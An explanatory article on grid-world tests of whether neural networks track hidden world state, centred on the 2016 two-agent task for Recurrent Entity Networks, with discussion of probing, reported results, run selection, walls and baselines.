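# Grid-world tests of whether a neural network keeps track of a simulated world

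## Hidden state in a simulated world, and two ways to test for it

Grid-world tracking tasks test whether a neural network can follow a changing situation when its input describes only the changes. A computer program writes a short story in which one or more agents (simulated figures with no goals of their own) stand on a grid of numbered cells, turn and move. The network takes in the story and must then give each agent's location. Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, introduced a version with two agents. The smallest example needs one agent, three lines and a question:

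```
agent1 is at (3,5)
agent1 faces-N
agent1 moves-2
where is agent1?
```

North adds to the second coordinate, so the answer is (3,7). That pair doesn't appear in the story, so a reader has to work it out from the starting cell, direction and distance. In a longer story, the reader has to keep doing this line by line.

### States, actions and the update rule

The world state is everything about the simulated world at a given moment that matters for what happens next. For one agent on an empty grid that means its cell and its heading (the direction it faces), and nothing else. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 cells and four headings, hence 400 possible world states for one agent and 160,000 for two. An action is whatever a line of the story reports the agent as doing. The update rule is the function that takes the current world state and an action and gives the next world state. Liu, Ash and colleagues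 (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write it as

q_t = δ(q_{t-1}, σ_t)

where σ_t is the action at step t, q_t is the world state after it, and δ is the update rule.

For the agent above, write the state as (x, y, h), with the heading h as a step of length one: north is (0,1), east (1,0), south (0,−1), west (−1,0). Then δ comes to very little:

- "Face k" turns (x, y, h) into (x, y, k). This is an absolute turn, since the old heading makes no difference to the new one.
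- "Move n" adds n times h to the cell and leaves the heading alone.
- "Turn left", in tasks that have it, turns a heading (a, b) into (−b, a). This is a relative turn, since the result depends on the old heading.

A complete rule must also specify what happens at the edge of the grid. Either the story generator never produces a move that would take the agent off the grid, or the agent stops at the edge.

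In the example, q_0 places the agent at (3,5), q_1 adds the heading north, and q_2 places the agent at (3,7), still facing north. Once q_2 is known, the first three lines are no longer needed, because later states depend only on the current state and the remaining actions. Two coordinates and a heading are therefore enough to track one agent through a story of any length, provided they are updated at every line.

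The hidden state is the part of the world state that never appears in the input and that the network has to infer. Here it is the cell after the move. With relative turns the heading becomes hidden as well. (Machine-learning papers also use "hidden state" for the vector of numbers that some networks carry from one input to the next. That vector is a part of the network, and whether it contains the world's hidden state is exactly what the experiments try to find out.)

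### Two senses of "world model"

Researchers use "world model" to mean either knowledge of a world's rules and layout (δ and the positions of the walls) or an estimate of its current state (q_t at a given line of a given story). A person can know the rules of chess without knowing the current position in a game, or see the position without knowing the rules.

A trained network plausibly stores the rules and the state in different places. The rules are the same in every story, so training can fix them in the weights, the numbers that stay constant once training ends. The state differs from story to story, so it has to be in the activations, the numbers the network computes afresh for each input. Henaff and colleagues describe their network this way, with the laws of the world in its parameters and the attributes of particular things in its stored vectors.

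They present the grid task as a measure of the ability to keep a world model in memory, which is the state sense of the term. In their conclusion, they distinguish keeping an estimate of the state from predicting how the state will evolve, and claim progress only on keeping the estimate. Current work on AI agents often puts more weight on prediction and dynamics. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's current action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) focuses on knowledge of an environment's structure and dynamics, which a model may pick up without being trained to. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) limit their definition to the representation of state and leave the effects of actions for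 later. They note that a network other researchers call a world model need not contain one under this definition. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) acknowledges that the term has no precise definition.

This ambiguity makes a score harder to interpret. A wrong location could come from a faulty rule for "move" or from losing count while using a correct rule, and the answer alone does not show which. A correct location shows that the network reached q_t, but not whether it computed the intermediate states q_1, q_2 and so on.

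### How three kinds of network read a story

A recurrent network reads its input in order and keeps a vector of fixed size, which it recomputes at every step from the old vector and the new input. This can be written h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t), where h is the stored vector (not the heading), u_t is the input and g is a learned function. The equation has the same form as the update rule, and Liu and colleagues point out that such a network can simulate any world of this kind as long as g can represent δ. The network updates once per input, however long the sequence is. Its weakness is that everything worth keeping has to fit into one vector. The most common recurrent design in this literature is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which adds gates that control what the vector keeps and what it overwrites.

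Memory networks do most of their computation after they receive a question. The basic model in *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) stores each sentence unchanged in the next free slot. Given "Where is the milk now?", it scores every slot against the question and retrieves "Joe left the milk". It then scores the slots again, against both the question and that sentence, and retrieves "Joe travelled to the office". From these it produces "office". The basic model does not compute where the milk is before it receives the question.

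Training that version required labels showing which sentences mattered. Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed this requirement in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) by making the lookup gradual. As *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (2016) describes it, the network compares the question vector u with each stored vector m_i, turns the matches into weights p_i that sum to one, and returns a weighted sum of the slots' contents. The result feeds into another lookup, or "hop", and more hops allow longer chains of inference.

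A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes all positions of its input in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position use information from the others (in language models, only from earlier ones), and a small network then transforms each position separately.

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, argue that transformers are very good at recalling past inputs, since attention reaches them directly, but that keeping a running estimate of something the inputs never show is harder for them. Suppose that layer 1 works out the state after the first action. Layer 1 processes all positions at the same time, so the position of the second action can use that result only in layer 2, and the state after the third action has to wait for layer 3.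 Each update moves the state up one layer, so a network with four layers has no layer left for a fifth update.

Fan and colleagues trained networks on toy programs of 100 statements that set, raise, lower and test a few variables. With three variables, a four-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy and an LSTM 82.8%. With five variables, the LSTM fell to 32.1%, which they attributed to its having to hold every value in a single vector. Doubling the transformer to eight layers raised its score on three variables to 47.4%, but lowered its score on five from 37.5% to 29.1%. If too few layers were the only problem, the score should not have dropped, so something else, perhaps difficulty of training, probably contributed too. They improved the transformer by letting each new position read the finished, top-layer results of earlier positions. This version scored 99.1% on three variables and 92.6%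 on five, but it had to process the input one step at a time.

The argument from depth also assumes that a network handles one action per layer. But a layer receives many actions at once and may be able to combine them. Liu and colleagues proved that there are ways to compute the correct state with far fewer layers than actions, which they call shortcuts.

### Asking the network and decoding it

Researchers check whether a network has the state right in two ways, and they call both probing. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a doctoral thesis, distinguishes "behavioral" from "diagnostic" probing. Plainer names are a test task for the first and a readout classifier for the second.

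A test task asks the network a question, such as "Where is agent1?", and marks the answer. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues built another such question out of chess notation. They trained a transformer on lists of moves, then gave it the start of a game followed by f1, the name of a square where a white bishop stood. The square the network predicts next serves as its answer to where that piece can go. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network has lost track of what stands on f1, since bishops do not move sideways. These predictions depend on chess strategy as well as the position, so Toshniwal and colleagues also scattered piece letters through the training games. They could then use the letter N to ask "where is there a knight?". After training on 200,000 games, the network gave a legal starting square for the named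 piece every time.

A readout classifier uses the network's activations instead of its answers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method, which is to train a second, usually small, model g to predict some property z from the activations f_l(x) that a trained network f produces at layer l for an input x. On the grid, z would be the agent's cell. The experimenter runs the network on a few thousand stories, records its activations after each one, trains g on most of these records, labeled with the true cells, and measures how often g is right on the rest.

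Correct answers do not show how a network works. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table. Few people would say such a program has a model of the game. Training a classifier to decode information from a network's activations can also mislead. Belinkov's review describes cases in which the classifier learned the task from its own training data, so its accuracy revealed little about the network. Even when the information is in the activations, the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

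A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021; a different Li) decoded the contents of seven beakers from the activations of language models that had processed descriptions of liquids being poured and drained. Their classifier was right for 75 to 76% of the entities. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed these results and found that 62.7% of the states were the same as the initial ones. In another 24.9% the beaker had ended up empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The classifier scored 86.8% on these easy cases and 3.1% on the remaining 12.4%, the only ones that required tracking.

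Kim and Schuster instead used a test task in which objects move among seven boxes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues later applied readout classifiers to language models on the same task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). At the last word before the answer, the classifiers decoded the contents of the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, against a chance level of about 50%. They decoded the locations of all the mentioned objects less than 30% of the time, against a chance level of about 12%. A model can therefore answer the questions fairly well without holding the whole world state in any form that a simple classifier can find.

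### Why researchers simulate, and where the stories came from

Both tests require the true state of the world, which is hard to get for ordinary text. Somebody has to decide where each character is at the end of each sentence, and novels are often vague about it. A simulator computes q_t as it generates the story, so the experimenter has the exact state after every line without anyone having to label it.

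New examples are also easy to generate, and there are far too many to memorise. With four directions to face and five distances to move, an agent has nine possible actions, so ten actions in a row give about 3.5 billion sequences for each of 100 starting cells, before removing those that leave the grid. Generated worlds also let the designer remove hints, since a cell such as (3,7) has no everyday associations. By contrast, Kim and Schuster observe that a language model may have learned from its training text that eggs tend to end up in bowls.

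The drawback of tests like the boxes is their artificial language. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that such tests are closer to solving a puzzle or executing a program than to understanding prose, and reports that on naturalistic stories, entity tracking appears in much smaller models than earlier work had suggested. The objection is a strong one if the question is about understanding language, but it matters little for the narrower question of whether a network can carry a state through a long run of updates.

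The grid stories are based directly on the bAbI tasks, which Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research published in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). The story of Joe and the milk, from the year before, came from a simpler simulator of the same type. The twenty tasks are modelled on the small separate checks that programmers write for software, and each is meant to isolate one skill, such as chaining two facts, counting, negation or finding a path. The simulator works like an old text adventure game. Characters go to places and get, drop or give objects, under constraints such as that nobody can pick up what someone else is holding. A simple grammar then turns a command like "joe get football" into a sentence, with "grabbed" or "took" for variety. Weston and colleagues regarded success on all twenty tasks as a prerequisite for full text understanding.

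Most of the bAbI location questions require little updating. "Mary travelled to the office" replaces all earlier information about where Mary was, and the answer is a word in that sentence. The harder versions chain two or three sentences. The path-finding task uses compass directions, but it asks for a route on a fixed map, whereas a grid story asks where a given route ends. In a grid story, the reader needs the previous cell and heading to work out a location from "moves two". Henaff and colleagues built their two-agent task so that a single answer could depend on nearly every line of the story.

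## The two-agent grid task of 2016

A short program writes the stories. It puts two agents at random on a 10×10 grid, with cells from (1,1) to (10,10), and gives each agent a heading straight after placing it. At every later time step it picks one of the two at random and has it turn or move. Henaff and colleagues set out the rules in an appendix:

- The program chooses between a turn and a move with equal probability.
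- Turns are absolute. The program picks north, south, east or west with equal probability, so about one turn in four repeats the heading the agent already had.
- A move covers 1 to 5 cells in the direction of the heading.
- If a move would take the agent off the grid, the program throws the action away and draws again until it finds a legal one.

The rules only forbid leaving the grid. The agents can pass through each other or share a cell, so neither affects the other. After the last action, the network has to give both agents' locations.

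Henaff and colleagues print one complete story of ten lines. Applying the update rule line by line gives these states:

| Line | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| agent1 is at (2,8) | (2,8) | not yet placed |
| agent1 faces-N | (2,8), north | not yet placed |
| agent2 is at (9,7) | (2,8), north | (9,7) |
| agent2 faces-N | (2,8), north | (9,7), north |
| agent2 moves-2 | (2,8), north | (9,9), north |
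| agent2 faces-E | (2,8), north | (9,9), east |
| agent2 moves-1 | (2,8), north | (10,9), east |
| agent1 moves-1 | (2,9), north | (10,9), east |
| agent2 faces-S | (2,9), north | (10,9), south |
| agent2 moves-5 | (2,9), north | (10,4), south |

The answers are (2,9) and (10,4). Agent 1's location depends on the three lines that give its placement, heading and single move. Five lines about agent 2 come between the heading and the move. Agent 2's location depends on seven lines, and leaving out any one of them gives a wrong cell.

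Henaff and colleagues use T for the length of a story, which, judging by the example, counts every line, including the placements. They say one answer can depend on up to T−2 facts, since at least two lines are about the other agent. Long stories almost never reach that maximum. With T = 40, the program assigns 36 actions after the four opening lines, and the chance that a particular agent gets all of them is about one in 69 billion. Each agent gets 20 lines on average, but some of those are turns that a later turn cancels before the agent has moved. By a rough count, a typical answer therefore depends on about a dozen lines, still several times the two or three facts needed for the harder bAbI location questions.

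The network also starts with no knowledge of the grid's geometry. Each cell is a single word in its vocabulary, like "milk" or "garden" in a bAbI story, and nothing in the input shows that (2,9) is next to (2,8). The network has to learn from training that (2,9) is one step north of (2,8), and how every other pair of cells is related. It picks its answer from the whole vocabulary. A random guess among the 100 cells would be right 1% of the time.

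### How the entity network updates its slots

Henaff and colleagues designed the Recurrent Entity Network for stories in which several things change at different times. It is a recurrent network whose stored vector comes in separate blocks, or slots. Slot j has a key w_j, which stays fixed once training ends, and contents h_j, which can change at every line. The network first condenses the line into one vector s. To do this it multiplies the vector for each word, number by number, with a learned vector for that position in the line, and adds up the results. Every slot then goes through the same four steps (c_j stands here for what the paper writes as h_j with a tilde):

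```
gate:       g_j = σ(s·h_j + s·w_j)
candidate:  c_j = φ(U h_j + V w_j + W s)
update:     h_j ← h_j + g_j c_j
normalise:  h_j ← h_j / |h_j|
```

The gate g_j is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the line can change slot j (σ maps any number into that range). It opens if the line matches the slot's key or its current contents. Henaff and colleagues illustrate the second case with an example in which Mary picks up a ball and then goes to the garden. The sentence about the garden does not mention the ball, but the ball's slot already contains something about Mary, so the sentence can open that slot's gate and update the ball's location too.

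The candidate c_j is the proposed change. The network computes it from the slot's old contents, its key and the new line, using matrices U, V and W that all the slots share. After adding the candidate, scaled by the gate, the network rescales the slot's vector to length one. Only the vector's direction can then carry information, and the network forgets because adding anything new turns the vector away from its old direction.

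Two slots would be enough for the printed story. Suppose training has produced one key that matches the word "agent1" and another that matches "agent2". At the eighth line, "agent1 moves-1", agent 1's gate opens and agent 2's stays almost shut, so agent 2's slot keeps (10,9) and east. Agent 1's slot holds (2,8) and north, which the candidate has to change to (2,9) and north.

Moves are difficult to handle because their effect depends on the heading. The distance comes from the line, through W s, and the heading comes from the slot, through U h_j. If φ left its input unchanged, "moves-5" would contribute the same vector, up to scale, whichever way the agent faced. Henaff and colleagues allow that choice of φ, but they also allow a function that treats negative numbers differently from positive ones, which can make the contribution depend on the heading. An example is max(0, n + 5k − 5), where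 n is the distance and k is 1 if the agent faces north and 0 otherwise. This equals n for an agent facing north and 0 for any other, since n is never more than 5. Four such units, one for each heading, could carry out any move in a single update. The equations allow this solution, but they don't show whether a trained network uses it.

To answer a question, the network turns the question into a vector q and compares it with the contents of every slot:

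```
p_j = softmax(q·h_j)
u   = Σ_j p_j h_j
y   = R φ(q + H u)
```

The first two lines are one hop of an end-to-end memory network, with slots in place of stored sentences, and u is the result of the lookup. H and R are further learned matrices, and y contains a score for every word in the vocabulary. This computation doesn't use the keys, so a slot's contents have to include whose location they describe. Otherwise, the question "where is agent2?" would have nothing to match. Henaff and colleagues set each slot's initial contents to its key, which labels the slot from the start. They found that this improved performance.

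This design suits the grid task well. In the version used, the slots do not interact directly, and neither do the agents. Because both slots use the same matrices, a rule learned from agent 1's moves immediately applies to agent 2.

### Errors up to 40 lines and beyond

Henaff and colleagues compared the entity network with an LSTM and an end-to-end memory network. The memory network had word vectors of 20 numbers and T−2 hops, enough to look up one fact per hop in the hardest possible story. The LSTM had 50 hidden units, and the entity network had five slots of 20 numbers each. The researchers tried three learning rates, trained each network from five random initialisations, and reported the best result. An error of 1 means every answer was wrong.

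| Network | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 0.09 | 0.633 | 0.896 |
| LSTM | 0 | 0.157 | 0.226 |
| Entity network | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 40 lines, the memory network is still right about ten times as often as random guessing. It is hard to say why it did not do better. With 38 hops, it has 38 chances to retrieve the wrong line, and the training signal has to travel back through every hop. Henaff and colleagues do not report its error on the training stories, which would help show whether the network could not represent the solution or training failed to find it.

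The LSTM probably fell behind because of its structure. It has to learn to leave agent 1's numbers unchanged while agent 2 moves, and it has to learn the effect of "moves-3" separately for each agent. Size does not explain the result, since Henaff and colleagues note that the LSTM had significantly more parameters than either rival. A standard LSTM with 50 units has at least 10,000 weights in its update step, against 1,200 in the entity network's U, V and W together. Nor was it short of storage, since it carries 50 outputs and 50 cell values from step to step, as many numbers as the entity network's five slots hold. An entity network with a single large slot would have tested the structural explanation, but Henaff and colleagues did not report one for the grid.

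They then trained an entity network on stories of 1 to 20 lines and tested it on stories of 20 to 80 lines. It made no errors at 20, 30 or 40 lines. The error was 0.01 at 50 lines, 0.03 at 60, 0.05 at 70 and 0.08 at 80.

The errors seem to come from something that builds up over many lines, because a fixed small chance of losing an agent at each line would not produce these figures. At a constant rate, a network with an error of 0.08 after 80 lines would have an error of about 0.04 after 40, but the measured error there was zero. The gate may be the cause. It never closes completely, so each line about one agent could slightly disturb the other's slot, until the stored direction is closer to the wrong cell than to the right one. If so, most of the wrong answers should be near misses, but this can't be checked because only error rates were published.

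Henaff and colleagues treat the network's answers as revealing its "internal world model", which is a claim about the current state. They also take its accuracy on longer stories to suggest that it "has learned the dynamics of the world", which is a claim about the update rule.

For the entity network, the claim about state has considerable support. The network does not keep the lines it has read. When it gets the question, it has only 100 numbers from an 80-line story, yet it gives the right cell 92% of the time. The slots must therefore contain information that determines the location, but not necessarily the current cell itself. A slot could hold the starting cell and the total displacement separately, and the network could add them when it gets the question.

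The claim about the update rule is weaker. Perfect accuracy at twice the training length rules out a network that has merely memorised patterns of 20-line stories. But the rule on this grid is the same at line 60 as at line 6, so a network that had learned it exactly and stored its results cleanly would not get worse as stories got longer. The entity network seems to have learned either a good approximation of the rule or the correct rule, applied to slightly imprecise stored contents. Henaff and colleagues also report results on longer stories only for the entity network, so it can't be compared with other networks there. An LSTM trained on stories of up to ten lines, where it too had zero error, might also have stayed accurate on somewhat longer ones.

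### What the slots held on a bAbI story

Henaff and colleagues looked inside a trained entity network on a bAbI task rather than the grid task. They chose the bAbI task in which a question about an object's location requires two facts, typically who carried the object and where that person went. To make the memory easier to interpret, they encoded sentences as plain sums of word vectors, ignoring word order, and tied each key to the vector of a particular word, so that "milk", "john", "kitchen" and so on each had their own slot.

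They then ran the network over a story and compared each slot with the possible answer words. For slot j, they computed φ(H h_j), much as the network does when it answers, and measured how closely the result aligned with each word's row in the output matrix R. This method uses the network's own output weights, so it doesn't need a separately trained classifier, which might have learned the task itself.

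In the story, John picks up a football in the bedroom, drops it in the hallway and goes to the kitchen. Mary carries the milk to the hallway and on to the garden, where she puts it down. Sandra and Daniel both end up in the hallway. The question is where the milk is. The word closest to each slot was "garden" for the milk, "hallway" for the football, "kitchen" for John, "garden" for Mary, and "hallway" for both Sandra and Daniel. All six locations are correct, although the question was only about the milk.

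By contrast, the slots for the kitchen, garden and hallway gave only their own names, and the bedroom's gave "hallway". None of these four slots recorded who or what was in the room. Henaff and colleagues think this is most likely because the task includes no questions about places, such as "who is in the kitchen?".

That explanation is slightly at odds with the claim in the paper's introduction that the network stores more than a specific question requires. The claim is true of a single question, because the network reads the story before the question and so has to keep Sandra's location in case she picks something up and someone asks about it. Across the whole task, however, the network seems to have stored little beyond what some question might need, so a world model in this sense is a record of the world shaped by the training questions. For example, John's slot held his location, but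 the kitchen's slot did not record that John was there.

The training questions in the grid task are only about locations. Judging from the bAbI result, a network of this kind would also have to store each agent's heading, because the next move depends on it. It would not need to store anything that affects neither a later move nor an answer, such as where an agent started or how many turns it has made. Henaff and colleagues do not report a readout from the grid network that would test this prediction.

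The bAbI readout is also weak evidence that a network will give each agent its own slot. Tying the keys forces the slots to hold information about particular entities, as Henaff and colleagues say, and they don't mention tying the keys when they describe the grid experiment. The network in that experiment had five slots for two agents and may have spread an agent over several of them.

A network can also track two agents without slots, so locating both correctly does not show whether it keeps separate records or a joint one. In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary recurrent network to follow two agents through a continuous square space, given each agent's speed and direction at every step. Nearly half of the 5,000 test paths had a median error below 10 centimetres. The network's units did not divide into one group for each agent, and their average response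 maps were nearly identical whichever agent's position the researchers used to draw them. Many units responded to where the agents stood relative to each other. Removing the units most specialised for any one spatial pattern reduced accuracy less than it did in networks trained on a single agent, which suggests that the code is spread over many units. However, the training target was the sum of the two agents' signals and did not indicate which agent was which, so training did little to encourage the network to keep them apart. The grid questions, by contrast, name the agent.

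### What the best of five runs hides

Neural networks start training from random weights, so the same design can succeed in one run and fail in another. Henaff and colleagues report only the best of five runs, so readers can't tell how often each network succeeded.

Reporting only the best of five runs affects the good results more than the bad ones. The best of five LSTMs had an error of 0.157 at 20 lines, so all five had at least that much, and the failure is fairly well established. An error of zero for the best entity network means that at least one run out of five solved the task. A design that solves the task in half of its runs would get a zero in the table 97% of the time, the same entry as a design that never fails. Even with a success rate of one in five, the entry would be zero about two times out of three.

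The practice of training a network several times and keeping the best run came from earlier work. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced *End-To-End Memory Networks*, they saw large variance on some bAbI tasks, so they trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. The memory network was trained half as many times on the grid. Henaff and colleagues also used ten runs on bAbI, citing high variance, and chose among them by accuracy on a separate set of validation stories. They do not state how they chose among runs on the grid.

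The paper's appendix shows how much the choice between reporting the best run and the average can matter. It compares the entity network with the Differentiable Neural Computer, another network with an external memory, after training each on all twenty bAbI tasks together. The Differentiable Neural Computer had the lower mean error in the best runs (3.8% against 7.38%) but the higher one when averaged over all runs (16.7% against 9.7%). Its average covers 20 runs and the entity network's only five, and more runs give more chances of a lucky one. The entity network looks steadier in this comparison, but its results still varied widely on the task that requires three supporting facts, where its average error was 29.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.3 percentage points, and its best run had an error of 10.6%.

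People who rebuilt the network from the paper had trouble with the same three-fact task. The *recurrent entity networks* code repository, an independent implementation, lists an error of 55% on it, against 4.1% in the paper, but comes within three points of the paper on the other tasks in the first half of its list. Mofakhami and Yavari, in *Reproduction of "Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks"*, covered the first seven bAbI tasks and had an error of 79.6% on the three-fact task, against a published 9.6%. Their comparison is loose because they took the published figures from the version that ignores word order, while their own network used it. That probably explains why they did far better than the paper on a task where word order matters (0.3% against 33.8%). They also had to guess how to set the keys, which they felt the paper had not explained in detail. Poor settings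 or an unlucky initialisation could account for both failures on the three-fact task.

Other evidence suggests that the entity network can be quite dependable. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, trained it on stories about what characters believe and found little difference between three initialisations. Memory networks varied a lot on the same stories, so the researchers plotted all of those networks' runs. The five grid results may well have been as close together as the entity network's results on these stories, and printing all five would have shown whether they were.

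Picking the best run also favors runs that were lucky in testing. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) examined a reported advantage of networks with memory in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds, and separated real differences between training runs from measurement noise. Noise accounted for 16% of the variance between runs for LSTMs and 37% for networks without memory. Most of the variance was therefore real, but re-testing saved LSTMs on new episodes changed whether the network counted as having learned the task in 8 of 30 runs. A generator that can produce any number of stories makes this noise easy to reduce. An error of zero on a large test set is very unlikely to be luck, but Henaff and colleagues do not give the size of their test set.

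### Reuse and replication

Henaff and colleagues presented the paper at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations, and other researchers soon began using the network, mostly on tasks other than the grid. *RelNet* (2017) added explicit relations between entities and reported zero error on 11 bAbI tasks, compared with 7 for the entity network. *Simulating Action Dynamics with Neural Process Networks* (2017) adapted the entity network as a baseline for tracking ingredients through recipes. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), the entity network did not do as well on the richer text of ProPara, a test of tracking where things are and whether they still exist through descriptions of processes, as it had on small synthetic worlds.

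Nematzadeh and colleagues also argue that a single correct answer on bAbI does not guarantee that a model has the state of the world right, an objection that applies in part to the grid task. Psychologists who test whether children understand false beliefs also ask control questions, such as where the object really is and where it was at the beginning. Nematzadeh and colleagues added such questions to their stories, and none of the networks they tested, including the entity network, succeeded on the whole set. The grid task does better than bAbI here because its questions cover both agents, but none of them covers the direction an agent is facing, which is part of the world state.

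No published replication of the grid results appears to exist. The two reimplementations and Facebook's public code for the network cover only bAbI, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to rebuild the generator from the appendix. That would be quick, but matching the original training would take more guesswork because the description omits the number of training stories, the choice of φ and the treatment of the keys.

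Later grid tests seem to have arisen independently. Fan and colleagues' 2020 random-walk task also came from Facebook AI Research, but their paper does not cite the 2016 one. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss bAbI as a predecessor, but not the two-agent task. They give current language models a starting grid of about 250 cells, a set of rules and a list of events, and ask for the entire final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the six models they tested, got every cell right in 95% of cases after one event and in 13% after 64 events.

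These numbers are not comparable with the entity network's 92% after 80 lines, because the language models had no training on the task and a single wrong cell counted as a failure. Most events, such as reflections, growing regions and merging cells, were also harder than a turn or a step. The closest match to the 2016 task is a set of problems in which pieces slide along straight lines until they hit an obstacle or reach a step limit. On those, GPT-5.6 Sol got the entire final grid right in 41 of 96 cases with 8 to 64 events.

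## What the difficulty settings control

The random-walk task that Fan and colleagues introduced in 2020 is smaller than the two-agent task, with one agent on an 8×8 grid. The two tasks differ in nearly every setting a designer can choose, and some of the differences make the random-walk task harder.

| Setting | Two-agent grid task | Random-walk task |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10×10 | 8×8 |
| World states | 160,000 (about 17 bits) | 256 (8 bits) |
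| Turns | absolute (north, south, east, west) | relative (left, right) |
| Moves | 1 to 5 cells | 1 cell |
| Move into a wall | the program draws another action | nothing happens |
| Starting cell | random, stated in the story | always the same, never stated |
| Length | 10 to 80 lines | 100 actions, then a reset |
| Questions | after the last line | after every action |

### Agents, grid size and step length

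Recording which of N states a world is in takes log₂ N bits. One agent on the 10×10 grid has 400 possible states, which require 8.6 bits, and two agents have 160,000, which require 17.3. Both amounts are tiny for networks that carry a hundred numbers from line to line, so a second agent adds difficulty mainly because the network has to keep two records separate. That difficulty is also limited, because the 160,000-state world consists of two 400-state worlds with the same rules. If the agents could block each other, a network could no longer treat them separately.

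A larger grid gives the network more to learn in training. On ten rows, a move of n cells is legal from 10 − n of them, so moves of one to five cells give 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 35 combinations of row and distance for each column and direction, and 1,400 in all. Because every cell in the two-agent task is named by an unrelated word, the network has to learn all 1,400 results from examples or discover the geometry that connects them. The random-walk task has 256 combinations of cell and heading, and a wall blocks the step in 32 of them. Much of the difference comes from the two-agent task's longer steps, which also let an agent cross the grid in two lines instead of the seven that the random walker needs.

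How much more training data a harder setting requires depends on the network. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found that as the number of states and the sequence length increase, the amount of training data needed grows much faster for transformers than for recurrent networks. This held even when the test sequences were no longer than the training sequences.

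Grid size includes the number of dimensions as well as the number of cells. In the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, the two-, three- and four-dimensional grids all have about 250 cells. The extra dimensions made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy after one event but lowered it greatly after 16. Out of 64 final grids, the model got 62, 60 and 61 right in two, three and four dimensions after one event, and 49, 21 and 17 right after 16 events.

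### Sequence length and the lines that matter

Papers report story length more prominently than any other setting, but it overstates the difficulty of the two-agent task. An absolute turn makes the previous turn irrelevant unless the agent has moved in between.

Agents often cancel a turn by turning again before they move. Turns are more common than moves because turns are always legal, while the program redraws illegal moves. The published rules imply about two turns for every move over a long story, so about two in three turns are cancelled by the same agent's next action. As a result, a typical answer after 40 lines depends on only about a dozen of those lines.

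Short stories are easier still. A ten-line story has six actions after the opening, about three for each agent, and each agent has an almost 30% chance of never moving. A program that repeats the starting cell would therefore be correct about 30% of the time on ten-line stories and about 5% of the time on 20-line stories. On 40-line stories, it would do little better than a random guess.

In the random-walk task, the heading after 100 actions depends on every left and right turn since the reset, so the stated length is closer to the number of actions that matter, at least for the heading.

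One remedy is to count the lines an answer depends on and report accuracy by that count. Xu and colleagues give another reason not to judge difficulty by length alone. They cut each history off at several points and asked about each version separately. Every model sometimes got a longer version right but a shorter version of the same history wrong.

### Walls

When the program redraws illegal moves, walls never change the arithmetic. An agent's cell is its starting cell plus the sum of its moves, exactly as on a grid without edges. However, the network can learn something from the fact that a move appears in the story at all. Suppose it reads:

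```
agent2 faces-S
agent2 moves-5
```

On a ten-row grid, this move is legal only from rows 6 to 10, so the agent must now be in rows 1 to 5, the lower half. The network can predict this without a record of the agent's earlier position. The printed story from 2016 ends with these two lines, and agent 2 does finish in row 4. If the next line were "agent2 moves-4", the agent would have travelled nine rows without turning, so it could only be in row 1.

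Let R be the distance between the highest and lowest rows an agent visits over some stretch of the story. The turns and moves alone determine R, which leaves only 10 − R possible rows for the agent at any point in that stretch. Once an agent has visited both the top and bottom rows, R is 9 and its row is certain. The same goes for columns, so in a long enough story the line that gives the starting cell becomes unnecessary.

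A correct answer after 60 lines does not prove that the network kept an accurate record through all 60. A network could lose track of an agent at line 20, then correct its estimate at line 35 because a legal move from the estimated position would take the agent off the grid. Nobody has tested whether the entity network did anything like this.

Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing actions without regard to where the agent is and ignoring the ones it can't carry out. The network therefore can't infer anything about the agent's position from the presence of an action in the input. It also has to account for walls. For example, suppose an agent two cells from a wall steps forward five times, turns around and steps forward three times. Adding up the steps puts it two cells ahead of where it started, but it ends up one cell behind because the wall blocked three of the first five steps.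 The network can identify the blocked steps only by keeping track of the agent's position.

Blocked moves also make the past matter less in another way. Seven consecutive steps forward take the agent to the edge of an 8×8 grid from any square, and after that its earlier position along that line doesn't affect the answer. With either treatment, then, the network has less of the past to track when the agent often meets walls.

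### Baselines to report

Random guessing gives 1% on the two-agent task, but several simple methods do better without tracking anything. A designer should report their scores next to the network's:

- *The most common cell.* An agent that reaches a wall while facing it has to stay until it turns, so agents collect at the edges. In long stories, each corner is the right answer nearly 3% of the time.
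- *The starting cell*, which matters most in short stories.
- *The last few lines.* This method ignores the first half of the story, say, and carries out the rest from the starting cell.
- *Legality alone.* This one deletes the starting cell and makes the best guess from which moves were possible.
- *The sum of the moves, ignoring walls*, for tasks in which walls block moves.

Against the first of these, the memory network's accuracy of about 10% at 40 lines looks less impressive than it does against 1%.

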